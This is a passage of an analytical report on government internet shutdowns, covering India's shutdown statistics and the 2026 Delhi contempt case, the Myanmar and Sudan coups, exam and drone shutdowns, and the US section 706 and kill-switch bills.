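The reasons for the shutdowns don't fit the legal explanation well. Business Standard reports that protests accounted for 8% of India's shutdowns in 2021 and 47% in 2025, while the share for communal violence rose from 6% to 24%. Access Now counted a little over a hundred shutdowns in 2021. In absolute numbers, protest shutdowns rose from roughly 8 to 30, and shutdowns over communal violence from about 6 to 16. If officials had become more careful about proportionality, protest shutdowns should have been among the first to decline, since they restrict political speech most directly.

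Kashmir better explains the national decline. Over the ten years to 2025, Jammu and Kashmir had 50.8% of India's shutdowns, compared with 8.1% in Manipur and 7.6% in Rajasthan, where school and recruitment exams were a common reason. Of the 84 shutdowns in 2022, 49 were in Jammu and Kashmir and 35 in the rest of the country. Unless Jammu and Kashmir had at least 30 of the 65 shutdowns in 2025, the rest of India had more that year than in 2022. Shutdowns could easily have fallen in Jammu and Kashmir while rising elsewhere.

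The drop in Kashmir may have come partly from officials finding other controls. The Wire reports that after they banned unauthorised VPNs there, phone searches led to around 800 arrests. Some of the drop could also come from how orders are counted. The 16 consecutive three-day orders of 2022 could have been four orders under the 15-day limit, with the same number of days offline. A state that stops publishing its orders will also appear to have improved. The procedure may still have had some effect, but the figures are weak evidence of it.

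### Twenty-four hours around Raisina Hill

The Supreme Court took five months to rule on Kashmir's blackout, but in October 2026 it responded to a shutdown in Delhi within a day of its end. The Cockroach Janta Party (CJP), a protest movement, had called a demonstration for 10 October against the chief election commissioner, Gyanesh Kumar, over alleged irregularities in the revision of the electoral rolls. Delhi Police refused permission, saying the organisers had given too little notice. On 9 October the court ruled out a complete ban on metro and other train services but allowed the authorities to regulate them to keep order, according to Outlook India's *Centre Defends October 10 Delhi Internet Shutdown In Supreme Court*.

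At ten that night, mobile data went off for 24 hours within four kilometres of Raisina Hill, the seat of the president and several ministries. Mint's *Delhi Protests* reports that the police also closed the entrances of 45 metro stations on 10 October and detained at least 7,000 protesters in Delhi and Mumbai.

At a special sitting on Sunday 11 October, the court found a prima facie case of contempt, meaning the allegations were strong enough to need an answer. It sent notices to Union Home Secretary Govind Mohan, Delhi's police commissioner and the head of the metro company. The order they had allegedly broken was about trains, and the loss of mobile data was only one of the petitioners' complaints, along with closed stations and unlawful detentions.

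The judges' new directions did address the internet, but press reports of them differ. Business Today's *'It was a proportionate measure'* quotes the court as saying that "internet facilities should function unhindered". Rediff's *No illegal detention; restore Net, metro services* (2026) says the judges asked for no disruption "subject to law and order conditions". With that qualification, the direction would leave the government most of the discretion it already had.

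In an affidavit on 14 October, quoted by Saxena (2026) in *Home Secy Apologises To SC After Contempt Notice*, Mohan apologised unconditionally but denied any deliberate breach. He defended the shutdown as a proportionate response to a police request and asked the court to change its order of 11 October so that the government could suspend the internet "in situations of necessity" under the existing safeguards. The next day, according to The Tribune's *CJP protests*, the solicitor general, Tushar Mehta, told the judges that an apology was normal in a contempt case. He wanted to correct reports that the government had nothing to say in its defence.

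The government's defence is fairly strong on scope. The shutdown covered about 50 square kilometres for one day and left broadband and Wi-Fi running, so it was far narrower than the Kashmir blackout or almost any shutdown in Egypt or Iran. The authorities were also reacting to recent events. Republic World's *Centre Apologises to Supreme Court Over Delhi Restrictions* reports that Mohan cited the police's experience of a protest on 20 July, and that summer's demonstrations had included violence and a planned march on Parliament. A government that has just seen a protest turn violent near its legislature can reasonably take precautions before the next one.

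Its case on necessity is weaker. The police commissioner said the measures had helped avert a major public-order situation, but his officers had also closed stations and detained thousands of people, so nobody can tell what the loss of mobile data contributed. The 2024 rules require the signatory to consider other reasonable means first. Press accounts of Mohan's four-page affidavit don't include any explanation of why those other measures wouldn't have been enough. The review committee was supposed to examine this question, but it had until 14 October to meet, four days after service had returned.

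At the latest hearing, on 3 November, the court considered a batch of petitions about the police response to the protests, including the internet restrictions. Much of the discussion had moved to the protesters' conduct. Hindustan Times' *No individual, group can occupy a designated protest site indefinitely* reported that the chief justice said nobody could occupy a protest site indefinitely, and that traders asked for a two-month ban on demonstrations in Delhi. On 15 October the judges had told Delhi Police to produce the orders restricting gatherings, which now fall under section 163 of a 2023 code, the successor to section 144. The petitioners' lawyer said the relevant order was still missing from the record, while Mehta said one of his affidavits contained the information, according to DNA's *Supreme Court's Landmark Order On Protests*. Neither newspaper reported a decision on the contempt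 notices or on Mohan's request to change the order of 11 October.

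## Myanmar and Sudan: shutdowns during military coups

In Myanmar in February 2021 and Sudan in October 2021, the military cut off the internet while overthrowing the government. In India, by contrast, an elected government has to answer for a shutdown order that a home secretary signs.

### Section 77 before the coup

Myanmar's shutdown power comes from its *Telecommunications Law* (2013), passed as the country was opening its phone market to foreign companies. Section 77 lets the communications ministry, "when an emergency situation arises", direct a licensed company to suspend a service, intercept messages or temporarily give up control of its equipment in the public interest. The section doesn't define an emergency, set a time limit or involve a judge. Section 78 requires companies to "make prior arrangements" for such measures. The official translation is clumsy, but this seems to mean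 that they must have the shutdown capability ready in advance.

Concerns about section 77 predated the coup. Telenor, a company majority-owned by the Norwegian state, ran one of Myanmar's largest mobile networks. Its *Authority Request Legal Overview* (2017) said it was unclear how the government would enforce the section. ARTICLE 19's *Myanmar* (2017), published the same month, recommended repealing section 77 and requiring a judge's approval before any emergency restriction on service.

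On 20 June 2019, the elected government led by Aung San Suu Kyi's party used Section 77 to stop mobile data in nine townships in Rakhine and Chin states. The army was fighting the Arakan Army, an ethnic armed group, there, and the ministry cited "disturbances of peace" and the use of the internet to coordinate illegal activities. According to ARTICLE 19's *Unplugged in Myanmar* (2021), the ministry lifted the order in five townships that September and reimposed it in February 2020. In August 2020 it restored 2G, which was reportedly too slow to load a web page. Aid groups and local politicians said many people in the area had not heard of the Covid-19 pandemic.

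The ministry also used section 77 to block 2,147 websites in March 2020, giving as one reason that they spread false news about the virus. Several belonged to ethnic news outlets that had covered the army but not the virus.

Civilians may not have made these decisions freely. The army still held a quarter of the seats in parliament and several ministries, and former officers made the decisions at the communications ministry, according to a Reuters investigation carried by the Taipei Times (2021). The Rakhine shutdown helped the army's war effort, so the generals may well have asked for it. But the order went out in an elected government's name, and the operators got used to obeying such orders.

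### Wire cutters, then a timetable

Soldiers in Myanmar entered data centres in several cities in the early hours of 1 February 2021, carrying rifles and wire cutters. They ordered technicians at gunpoint to switch off the internet, and they cut cables without knowing what the cables were, according to Deccan Herald's *A digital firewall in Myanmar, built with guns and wire cutters*, a republished New York Times report. At one site where staff resisted, soldiers smashed monitors to threaten them.

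The shutdown in Myanmar affected operators unevenly. *A multi-perspective view of Internet censorship in Myanmar* (Padmanabhan, Filastò and colleagues, 2021) found that the number of reachable address blocks fell by 46%, from 695 to 376. Telenor and Ooredoo, the two foreign-owned mobile operators, began to lose service at 3:30 a.m. The state-backed operator MPT and Mytel, which the military part-owns, went down about three hours later, but almost completely. Two other providers had no significant outage. Most service was back by the afternoon. Padmanabhan and colleagues infer that Myanmar had no single nationwide switch and that each company acted on its orders at a different time.

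On 3 February the junta, acting through the ministry, ordered providers to block Facebook under section 77, citing misinformation and threats to stability. The order was due to expire at midnight on 7 February, but the block continued. On 6 February, as protests grew, the ministry told mobile operators to shut down their data networks, and most of the country was offline for about 28 hours. Telenor's *Data network restored in Myanmar* (2021) records that the ministry cited the telecommunications law, "fake news", national stability and the public interest in its shutdown directive.

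From 15 February, almost the whole country lost the internet for 72 consecutive nights, normally from 1 a.m. to 9 a.m. Most providers now went down and came back at the same times. The junta had put officers from the army's Signal Corps in charge of the telecoms department, which may help explain the better coordination.

Daytime access also shrank as mobile data stopped on 15 March, public Wi-Fi on 17 March and fixed wireless services on 1 April. Only wired connections remained, and the country had roughly 600,000 home fibre lines for about 54 million people. The nightly cuts ended on 28 April, but the mobile restrictions continued. In May the ministry sent providers an allowlist that included Tinder, WhatsApp and Instagram but not Facebook or Twitter. ARTICLE 19 found that users could still reach many sites that were presumably not on the list, so providers seem to have applied it loosely.

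### What Telenor did

Telenor kept a public list of the orders it received. The list (Telenor, 2021) has 12 entries for the first two weeks of February. Telenor calls the first a "forced nationwide network shutdown" and each of the others a "directive". It describes seven of the directives to block addresses or services as temporary "but open ended", meaning they had no expiry date.

Telenor assessed each directive for its legal basis, necessity, proportionality and effect on human rights, but it didn't refuse the main shutdown orders. It said it didn't believe the Facebook block was necessary or proportionate, then carried it out. On 6 February, it justified complying by saying it had to follow local law and protect its staff. Vodafone had defended itself in Egypt in much the same way.

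Telenor stopped publishing its list of the junta's directives on 14 February, saying only that it was "currently not possible" to disclose them. It later explained that further disclosure could seriously endanger its people. Four sources told Reuters that Telenor and Ooredoo executives who protested had been warned to stay quiet or lose their licences. Telenor still complained publicly and to the regulator after mobile data stopped in March. But no other operator had been publishing the orders, so outsiders had to use network measurements and leaks to work out what the junta was demanding.

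On 8 July 2021 Telenor agreed to sell its Myanmar business to M1 Group, a Lebanese conglomerate, for $105 million. Telenor said in September that staying would have required it to activate interception equipment for the authorities, which would have breached Norwegian and European sanctions. As of 16 February 2022 it hadn't activated the equipment. By then the authorities were preventing some of its employees from leaving the country. Telenor (2022) announced that the sale had closed on 25 March.

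The sale protected Telenor better than it protected Telenor's customers. Myanmar Now's *Military-linked conglomerate set to own 80% of Telenor Myanmar* reported that M1's local partner, Shwe Byain Phyu, would gain control of the data of more than 18 million subscribers. Telenor called the sale the least harmful option. That claim is hard to dismiss, because closing the network would have cut off phone service for millions of people and probably left the equipment and records in the country anyway.

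Telenor had also handed over some customer data itself. In April 2026 a Swedish non-profit filed a class action in Norway, seeking €9,000 for each customer whose data the Myanmar subsidiary had shared with the junta. SOMO's *Myanmar customers sue Telenor for sharing private data with military* says the claimants know of at least 1,253 phone numbers. Telenor replied that it had no real choice, according to Hallam's *Telenor faces lawsuit for giving Myanmar junta customer data* (2026). A Norwegian court may have to decide how far coercion excuses a company that complies.

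### Myanmar in 2025

The coup led to a civil war, and the shutdowns changed with it. Rosson and Anthonio count at least 95 shutdowns in Myanmar in 2025, including some imposed by actors outside the country. That was the most in the world and 30 more than in India. Many of the junta's shutdowns were local. In late January 2025, its forces cut the internet and phone lines in Tamu township, near the Indian border, during air strikes nearby. An aid worker said people there had learned to treat a lost signal as a warning and go straight to their shelters.

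The junta also acquired better filters, so it can now choose what to block instead of cutting cables at random as it did in 2021. Tech Policy Press' *Fourth Year Under Myanmar Military’s Digital Iron Curtain* reports that the Chinese company Geedge Networks played a key role in installing firewall systems at the country's internet gateways. Human Rights Myanmar's *How the military blocked independent media during the 2025-6 elections*, which draws on 198,000 network measurements, found that the blocks imposed after the coup remained in place five years later.

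### Sudan: generals, regulator and court

Sudan's military cut the internet twice in under three years. The first shutdown came after the army removed the longtime president, Omar al-Bashir, in April 2019. On 3 June, security forces attacked a protest camp outside army headquarters in Khartoum, killing more than 100 people by doctors' counts. The ruling Transitional Military Council shut down mobile internet access nationwide for about five weeks, calling the internet a threat to national security.

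A lawyer, Abdelazim Hassan, sued his mobile operator, Zain, for failing to provide the service he had paid for. In late June a court ordered Zain to reconnect him, and for a while he was one of very few people in Sudan with mobile data, because he had sued only on his own behalf. On 9 July a court issued a broader order, and service returned. The generals had reached a power-sharing deal with the civilian opposition four days earlier, which may also have contributed.

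The second shutdown began on 25 October 2021, when General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, the head of the armed forces, dissolved the government formed under that deal. His order cited national unity and security as grounds for the cut, and the armed forces law and a 1997 emergency law from Bashir's time as its legal basis. According to Global Voices' *In Sudan, the court stands on the side of unrestricted access* (2021), operators first disabled the settings that connect phones to mobile data. About half a day later, service came back for two hours. The operators then blocked traffic from abroad but kept local services such as banking and taxi apps running.

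Hassan went back to court, this time with a consumer protection group, and again based the case on customers' contracts. On 9 November a Khartoum judge ruled against the three main operators, Zain, MTN and Sudani. Early reports, including Reuters' *Court orders restoration of Sudan internet access* (2021), described a general order to restore service, but Global Voices says the order covered only the complainants' SIM cards. The court also said service should continue during any appeal, according to Middle East Eye's *Sudan coup*, but the operators did not reconnect the country.

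On 11 November the court ordered them to restore service to every subscriber. The same day, the head of the telecoms regulator told them to keep the internet off. He called the state of emergency a "sovereign decision" that outranked any other institution's decision, and cited his agency's duty under a 2018 law to protect national security.

The operators now had two conflicting orders, and they obeyed the regulator. Global Voices reports that the court then issued warrants to arrest the companies' chief executives and hold them until service returned. Mobile data began to return on 18 November, after 25 days, but social media remained restricted. On 24 November the court ordered an end to those restrictions too, and NetBlocks confirmed that the main providers had lifted them.

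Global Voices attributes the reconnection to the warrants, which is plausible because a chief executive is much easier to arrest than a general. But the companies also had a financial reason to press for an end to the shutdown, since together they were losing $6 million a day, according to Al Jazeera figures in Internet Society's *National shutdown*. And on 21 November Burhan signed a deal reinstating the civilian prime minister, which may explain the return of social media better than the last court order does. The operators had obeyed the generals for nine days after the first ruling, so the courts can at most have shortened the shutdown.

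### What a shutdown does for a coup

A coup depends on opponents being slow to organise. On 4 June 2021 Myanmar's junta cut all internet access for an hour during a press conference by the rival National Unity Government. Cutting mobile data also pushed people from encrypted apps to ordinary calls and texts, which the army could intercept more easily. Protests in Myanmar still grew during the first weeks of nightly cuts.

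Shutdowns also hide violence. The UN's special rapporteur on Myanmar said the nightly cuts gave security forces impunity for arrests and crackdowns. Mobile data stopped in mid-March, just as killings of protesters were rising sharply, so people could no longer quickly upload videos of the killings. In Sudan in 2019, the blackout began with the attack on the protest camp.

The new rulers also learn from a shutdown whether companies will obey them. A telecoms company that follows the regulator's order on the first day of a coup has in effect accepted whoever now controls the regulator. Padmanabhan and colleagues suggest that in a country with several providers, outsiders could use how uniformly the providers go offline as one indicator of how firmly a regime is in control.

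### Whether the soldiers needed the law

Myanmar and Sudan suggest that a shutdown power and any standing capability that comes with it pass to whoever seizes the state. In Sudan, Bashir's government left behind the emergency law and the 2018 telecoms law. The transitional government kept them, and Burhan and the regulator then used them against that government. Global Voices argues that Burhan's use of these laws was unconstitutional because he had taken power in a coup, but the operators still complied.

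One objection to focusing on shutdown statutes is that armed soldiers don't need them. On 1 February 2021, Myanmar's soldiers could shut down networks without a written order, and Telenor noted on its website that the new authorities were still "establishing procedures for issuing directives". One industry source told Reuters that companies obeyed because soldiers could otherwise "come in with guns and cut the wires". By 1 April, the junta was emailing at least one provider to cut off fixed wireless service, without giving a reason or legal basis. If the generals had lacked a suitable law, they could have decreed one, as they did when they rewrote parts of the penal code within two weeks of the coup.

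This objection is right about the first night but less convincing about the following months. Force produced a patchy outage that lasted a few hours. Turning a dozen networks off at 1 a.m. and back on at 9 a.m. for 72 nights required engineers to come to work and follow instructions. Threats can make engineers comply, but section 77 made their compliance easier to secure. Telenor's rules required a written order with a legal basis, and the ministry could supply one in a form the company had already accepted in Rakhine. The law also gave executives a respectable reason to comply. ARTICLE 19 suggests that the junta barely changed the shutdown provisions because they were already so broad, and notes that the junta liked to present its actions as lawful.

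The surveillance equipment is a stronger example of inheritance than the statute, because a decree can't produce equipment immediately. In the months before the coup, the ministry ordered telecoms companies to install systems that would let the authorities listen to calls and read messages without asking the companies. Budget documents from Suu Kyi's government include a planned $4 million purchase of interception products. After the coup, the army traced SIM cards and intercepted calls. One executive said the companies had always known that the army would control the system, so the generals may have been equipping themselves rather than inheriting a tool that civilians had built. The effect was similar, because an elected government's ministry gave the orders and its budget included the money.

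A narrower law would not have kept soldiers out of the data centres. If section 77 had required a judge's approval, as ARTICLE 19 proposed in 2017, the junta could have repealed the requirement or found a compliant judge. But the operators would have had a lawful reason to hesitate in the first days, when the army's control over them was weakest. Sudan's operators had a court order from 9 November and still took nine days to restore service.

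## School exams, drones and public morals: how the reasons for shutdowns widened

The best-known early shutdowns were all responses to protests. TechRadar's *The Sound of the Silenced* lists Guinea in 2007, Iran in 2009 and Egypt in 2011. Governments have since cut off networks to protect exams, stop drones, enforce public morals and collect permit fees. York (2026) calls shutdowns "a routine measure" in *Digital Hopes, Real Power*. Exams are the clearest example of this routine use, because they are scheduled months ahead and are not emergencies.

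### Exam mornings

Syria and Iraq started cutting the internet during end-of-year school exams in 2015, according to APC, a network of internet-rights groups. Algeria followed in 2016, Mauritania in 2017, and then Sudan. The official reason is to prevent cheating.

Iraq shuts down the internet for exams more than any other country. On 19 May 2026, its communications ministry announced cuts for the coming exams, and the Internet Society (2026) recorded that the country of about 47 million people went offline from 6:00 to 7:30 the next morning. Those cuts were for middle-school exams, and another series for vocational schools began on 13 June. At least one expected cut apparently didn't happen, since traffic stayed up. In the second round of middle-school exams, which ran until 12 September, each cut lasted 50 minutes instead of 90.

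The number of cuts has changed less than their length. The Internet Society counted 55 in Iraq in 2023 and 46 in 2024, and Access Now's figures for 2025 add up to 52. The cuts happen in the early hours, which suggests that officials mainly want to stop papers leaking before an exam starts. If 50 minutes is enough for that, the earlier cuts were longer than necessary.

Syria's exam shutdowns are also nationwide and have usually lasted several hours in the early morning. The government that replaced Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 continued them in 2025, according to Access Now's *KeepItOn 2025 Internet Shutdowns Report* (2026).

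Exam questions leaked on social media in Algeria in 2016, which gave the government a real problem to solve. In 2018 it turned off the whole internet for up to two hours at a time. In 2025 it took the narrower step of blocking messaging apps during exams, though this still affected the whole country. According to Access Now's *Tell MENA authorities*, Jordan blocked no apps in 2023 but blocked WhatsApp and Telegram in 2024. It blocked messaging apps again in 2025. Access Now's *#NoExamShutdown* (2026), a report card published on 27 October, describes exam shutdowns as continuing across the region.

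Indian states have ordered exam shutdowns mostly for recruitment exams, in which huge numbers of people compete for government jobs. Rajasthan suspended mobile internet in many districts for most of a day in September 2021 to protect a teacher-recruitment exam. The exam paper leaked anyway, and the state later cancelled part of the exam. When Jharkhand cut mobile data for several hours during an exam in September 2024, its high court told the state not to do so again without the court's permission. India is not among the six countries where Rosson and Anthonio found exam shutdowns in 2025.

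The practice returned in another form in June 2026, when the central government blocked Telegram nationwide until 22 June, ahead of a repeat of the medical entrance exam, NEET. It used section 69A of the Information Technology Act, which allows it to block online content. The Week's *Why Sarthak Siddhant, Nisarga Adhikary are not impressed* (2026) reports that officials were worried about Telegram's editing feature, because someone could post a message before the exam, insert the real questions afterwards, and make it look as if the paper had leaked. The government was therefore trying to stop false claims of cheating as well as cheating itself. Siddhant, a student activist, objected that many people used Telegram for study and business, and Adhikary, an ethical hacker, said that users could easily bypass the block with proxies.

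A month later, people in Delhi were protesting about the leaked NEET paper, and the authorities suspended the internet in the city centre five times between 20 and 25 July. NDTV's *8 Times In 10 Months* (2026) says most of these cuts lasted between 8 and 24 hours. A failure of exam security had led to shutdowns for public order, the original purpose of India's shutdown power.

Evidence that exam shutdowns reduce cheating is scarce. APC says that questions still leak and that offline cheating is widespread. The Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre point out that candidates can cheat through an ordinary phone call and a hidden earpiece. Shutdowns therefore can't stop all cheating, but they might still keep a leaked paper from reaching the whole country within minutes. Comparing exams held with and without a shutdown would be more useful, and Jordan's 2023 and 2024 exams might allow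 this. Until a government can produce evidence of this kind, it has a weak case for disconnecting millions of people who aren't taking the exam.

### Drones in Russia and "immorality" in Afghanistan

Russian authorities have cut mobile internet in region after region since May 2025, often saying they are countering Ukrainian drones. This is plausible in principle, because Ukraine has struck targets deep inside Russia and a drone with a SIM card can use the mobile network to find its position or send video to its pilot. Cutting mobile data removes that link, but it does nothing against a drone that navigates by satellite or stored maps.

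Access Now (2026) says there is "limited evidence" that the cuts are necessary. It reports disruptions in virtually every region of Russia and connects some of them to major political events. Air defence alone doesn't easily explain that pattern, because the threat can't be the same everywhere in such a large country. But outsiders can't easily check whether a particular cut stopped a particular drone, because that would take military evidence.

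In September 2025 Russia's digital ministry published a list of domestic services that would keep working during the mobile internet cuts, an allowlist method that Iran also uses. The list did not cover everything people needed. A parent told Access Now's researchers that month that children were going round their relatives' flats looking for a connection for their schoolwork.

In mid-September 2025 the Taliban cut fibre-optic internet in several Afghan provinces, and provincial officials said the aim was to prevent immorality. On 29 September the whole country lost internet and most phone service for about two days. Taliban officials then denied that they had banned the internet and said that old cables needed replacing. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the reason provincial officials had given two weeks earlier.

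Rosson and Anthonio see the shutdowns as part of a wider censorship effort that had included an attempt to ban smartphones. They say the internet was the last link to outside information for women and girls, whom the Taliban have barred from education and work. The cuts also hampered relief after a deadly earthquake. The national shutdown further constrained aid operations and journalism, according to allAfrica (2026).

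Morality is an unusually open-ended reason for a shutdown because exams and riots end, but officials can always say that immorality continues. The Afghan blackout was still short, probably because the Taliban's administration and the country's banks also needed the network.

Governments gave other new reasons for shutdowns in 2025. Albania banned TikTok for a year after one teenager killed another. Papua New Guinea's police minister shut down Facebook for two days over "misinformation and pornography", just as the prime minister was due in court in a corruption case. Nepal blocked 26 platforms that had failed to register with the government. Officials in Chad cut off Starlink, the only internet service in two refugee camps, for three days by suddenly demanding permit fees.

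### Whether the reasons really multiplied

The Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre count 17 exam shutdowns in 2019, 85 in 2024 and 59 in 2025. Protest shutdowns fell from 49 in 2019 to 23 in 2024.

Better record-keeping could explain some of this. The dataset labels orders "government action" when researchers can't establish a specific motive, and the number of these cases fell from 119 in 2019 to 22 in 2025. That fall is larger than the rise in exam shutdowns, so in theory relabelling could account for the whole rise. The dataset's auditors acknowledge that motives are harder to identify in older cases. But probably few of the "government action" cases were exam shutdowns, which are among the easiest to recognise because they follow a published timetable and ministries often announce them.

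The number of exam shutdowns depends on what is counted. Iraq's morning cuts alone made up more than half of the exam shutdowns the Internet Society recorded in 2024. Access Now, whose method is closer to counting decisions, recorded at least 16 in seven countries in 2024 and 11 in six countries in 2025. Those 11 were less than 4% of all the shutdowns it recorded in 2025. Conflict accounted for 125 and protests and political instability for 64, together about 60% of the total. Newer reasons for shutdowns have been added to the older ones without replacing them.

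More people are also looking for shutdowns. The #KeepItOn coalition had 210 member organisations when it reported on 2019 and more than 366 when it reported on 2025. A larger network will find more small and unusual cases. Researchers also have to judge many of the motives themselves, because officials often don't explain them. Global Voices' *Reporting when the internet goes dark* (2026) explains that Access Now's team uses local media, UN contacts and regional partners to determine each shutdown's main cause. Schneier on Security's *How Governments Turn the Internet into a Weapon* (2025) says that in a run of major shutdowns that autumn, the authorities gave an official justification for only one.

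Even so, better reporting can't explain why a ministry announces a shutdown for exams or a provincial official cites immorality, because these are new public reasons. The reasons began to multiply no later than 2015, and the range was already wide by 2021. *Internet Shutdowns* (2021), from Google's Jigsaw unit, listed national security, misinformation and exam cheating. But the steep rise in exam shutdowns after 2019 is due in large part to repeated shutdowns in a few countries.

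### Shutdowns with no end date

Some shutdowns also outlast their original reasons. Rosson and Anthonio (2026) report in *Deliberately forgotten* that indefinite shutdowns are increasing every year. Their annual survey had already found 75 shutdowns, in 33 countries, that continued from 2025 into 2026. One is on Annobón, an island in Equatorial Guinea where the government cut off the internet in July 2024 after a crackdown on protesters. Residents have had to travel abroad to get online.

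The October research uses anonymous testimony from people in Myanmar, Sudan, Gaza, Annobón and elsewhere. CircleID's *Access Now Documents Years-Long Internet Shutdowns Across Conflict Regions* reports that new restrictions have also raised fears of isolation in Ethiopia's Tigray region, where access had already been disrupted for more than two years. Access Now argues that people may still lack a usable connection after officials announce the end of a shutdown, because the authorities may keep some controls or war may have destroyed the equipment.

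The word "indefinite" covers both shutdowns where a government refuses to restore service and those where nobody can. These need different remedies. An expiry date in the law could force a government to reconsider the shutdown in Annobón, but it wouldn't repair a damaged cable. In Al Hudaydah, Yemen, Houthi forces sabotaged fibre lines in September 2020, and the resulting shutdown lasted 523 days. Some of the yearly increase in shutdowns may also be accumulation, since those that never end are counted again each year along with new ones.

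Feldstein, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes short disruptions turning into longer-term controls and questions whether "shutdown" is still the right word. The original trigger may no longer matter for the people affected, because nobody has to show that it still exists.

### How use widens

Vague legal wording is the explanation with the most direct evidence. Papua New Guinea's government had presented its national security law as a measure against terrorism and cybercrime, but the minister used it against pornography. Indian states stretched "public safety" to cover job exams. Vague wording isn't necessary, though, since the Taliban didn't need a statute.

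Syria offers good evidence that existing capability also matters. Its new rulers had strong political reasons to reject Assad's methods, yet they kept his exam shutdowns in their first year. They inherited both the means to shut down the country's internet and an established practice of doing so during exams, and it's hard to say which mattered more.

The idea that each further order is easier on officials than the last is mostly inference. Iraq's ministry announced months of cuts at once, and its staff presumably find later cuts easier than the first. Most of the losses fall on people other than the officials. But a new order can also badly damage the government that gives it, as happened in Nepal. The platform ban there set off protests that grew to include corruption and the economy, more than 75 people were reportedly killed, and the prime minister resigned the day after the ban ended.

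Officials rarely face a penalty for misusing the power. In Egypt, for example, the fines were annulled. The lack of penalties probably encourages further use, though none of these cases proves it. Jharkhand is weak evidence that courts can limit such use, because its court required a judge's permission for the next exam shutdown.

Some statistical evidence suggests that governments imitate each other's shutdowns. Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre looked at countries with no earlier shutdown in their data, year by year from 2020 to 2025. The chance of a first shutdown was 9.5% if a country across a land border had an active shutdown the year before, and about 1% otherwise. They warn that neighbours often share wars, election cycles and unrest, so the association doesn't prove that one government copied another.

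The data are also limited because they begin in 2019, so a shutdown recorded as a country's first may be a return to an old practice. The Internet Society recorded Mauritania's first exam shutdowns in 2024, although APC dates the practice there to 2017. The spread of exam shutdowns from Syria and Iraq to Algeria, Mauritania and Sudan looks like imitation, but the evidence is the order of dates, not any official's account of where the idea came from.

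These conditions do not seem to make growth in shutdowns inevitable. India has loose legal triggers, a practised system for giving orders and few penalties, yet NDTV, using figures from the Software Freedom Law Centre, reports only 32 shutdowns there by 10 October 2026, compared with 136 in 2018. Use still widened in Delhi, which had eight of the 32, more than anywhere else in India. July's cuts there were all in the centre, but October's also reached outlying areas such as Bawana and Nangloi.

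## The US president's 1934 power and the internet kill-switch bills of 2009 to 2011

India's officials order an internet shutdown every week or two. In the United States, a 1934 law lets the president close communications stations, but no president appears to have used it against an internet service. Between 2009 and 2011, senators proposed bills to create new emergency powers over computer networks. They said these powers would be more precise than the 1934 one, but opponents called them an internet kill switch. None of the bills became law, and the 1934 power is still in force.

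### Section 706

The power comes from section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which appears as section 606 of title 47 of the U.S. Code. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law traces it to the Radio Act of 1912. At first the president could close only radio stations. On 18 December 1941, eleven days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems* (1941) recommended similar powers over telephone and telegraph lines. Congress added them on 26 January 1942.

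The president can use the radio power after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, or "a state of public peril or disaster or other national emergency", or to preserve US neutrality. He can use the wire power only after proclaiming a war or threat of war involving the United States. In either case, he must judge the measure necessary for national security or defence, but he doesn't need anyone else to agree.

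After that, the two powers are much alike. The president can suspend the communications regulator's rules, close a station and remove its equipment, or put a government department in charge of it. During an actual war he can also order carriers to prioritize communications he considers essential.

The radio power has no end date, but the wire power expires six months after the war or threat ends, or sooner if both houses of Congress pass a concurrent resolution, which doesn't need the president's signature. Congress may no longer be able to end the power this way, because in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court struck down another law that let Congress override the executive without presenting a bill to the president.

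The government must pay owners "just compensation" when it uses or controls their equipment. The president sets the amount, and an owner who thinks it too low gets 75% of it and can sue for the rest. The section provides no compensation to an owner whose station the president closes, so under its terms a closure costs the government less than a takeover. It also provides none to customers who lose service in either case.

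The section gives judges a role only in compensation disputes, although a company or user could still challenge an order on constitutional grounds. Refusing to obey an order is a crime. A company faces a fine of up to $5,000, which is trivial for a large operator, but an individual who wilfully disobeys can go to prison for up to a year, or up to 20 years if the aim was to injure the United States.

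JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) describes the section as "rarely (if ever) invoked". This is fair for recent decades but not for the Second World War. On 10 December 1941, President Franklin Roosevelt issued an order on the use and control of radio stations, which stayed in force until 1947. According to Reason, a libertarian magazine, he also told his press secretary that the government should take over one of the national broadcast networks, though the government never did.

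### Whether it reaches the internet

The Communications Act defines wire communication as the transmission of signals of all kinds by wire, cable or a similar connection. Fibre-optic lines and the routers attached to them fit that definition fairly well. In June 2010 Philip Reitinger, a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that the government might be able to direct companies' response to a cyberattack under section 706 and other laws he didn't specify. The committee interpreted section 706, in its *Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act of 2010* (2010), as allowing the president to take over wire communications or shut a network down.

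This reading is open to doubt. Congress wrote the wire provision for telephone exchanges and telegraph offices, and "facility or station" is an awkward description of a cloud service. A court might hesitate to find such a large power over speech in a wartime amendment from 1942. The trigger is another obstacle, because an attack by a criminal gang, or even by foreign spies, isn't obviously a threat of war.

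The trigger is a weaker safeguard for mobile internet. A phone connects to its tower by radio, so a president could argue that the radio power applies, and that power can be used in any "national emergency". *Section 706 of 47 U.S.C. 606, Priority Communications*, a training page from FEMA, the federal disaster agency, describes the section as giving the president access to commercial communications, including cellular networks, in such an emergency. The page is not a legal opinion, and access for public warnings is very different from a shutdown. But if the argument is right, people who go online by phone have less protection than people with a fixed line, for reasons that made sense in 1942 but make little sense now.

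Nobody has tested any of this in court, since no president appears to have tried it. The Senate committee was more concerned that the law might not authorize milder measures. It thought section 706 allowed the president to shut down a whole network, but it wasn't sure he could order a company to block one piece of malicious traffic, or tell a power company to protect its computers.

### Rockefeller and Snowe's bill

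Senators Jay Rockefeller, a Democrat, and Olympia Snowe, a Republican, introduced the Cybersecurity Act of 2009, S. 773, in April 2009. The bill would have let the president declare an emergency over a cyberattack and order the "limitation or shutdown" of traffic to or from any compromised network belonging to the government or to critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks. The president would also have decided which private networks counted as critical, and could have disconnected them on national-security grounds.

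The emergency clause had no time limit and gave Congress and the courts no role. In a statement republished in beSpacific's *Senate Staff Working Draft of Cybersecurity Act of 2009*, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, said the clause would give the president "unfettered power".

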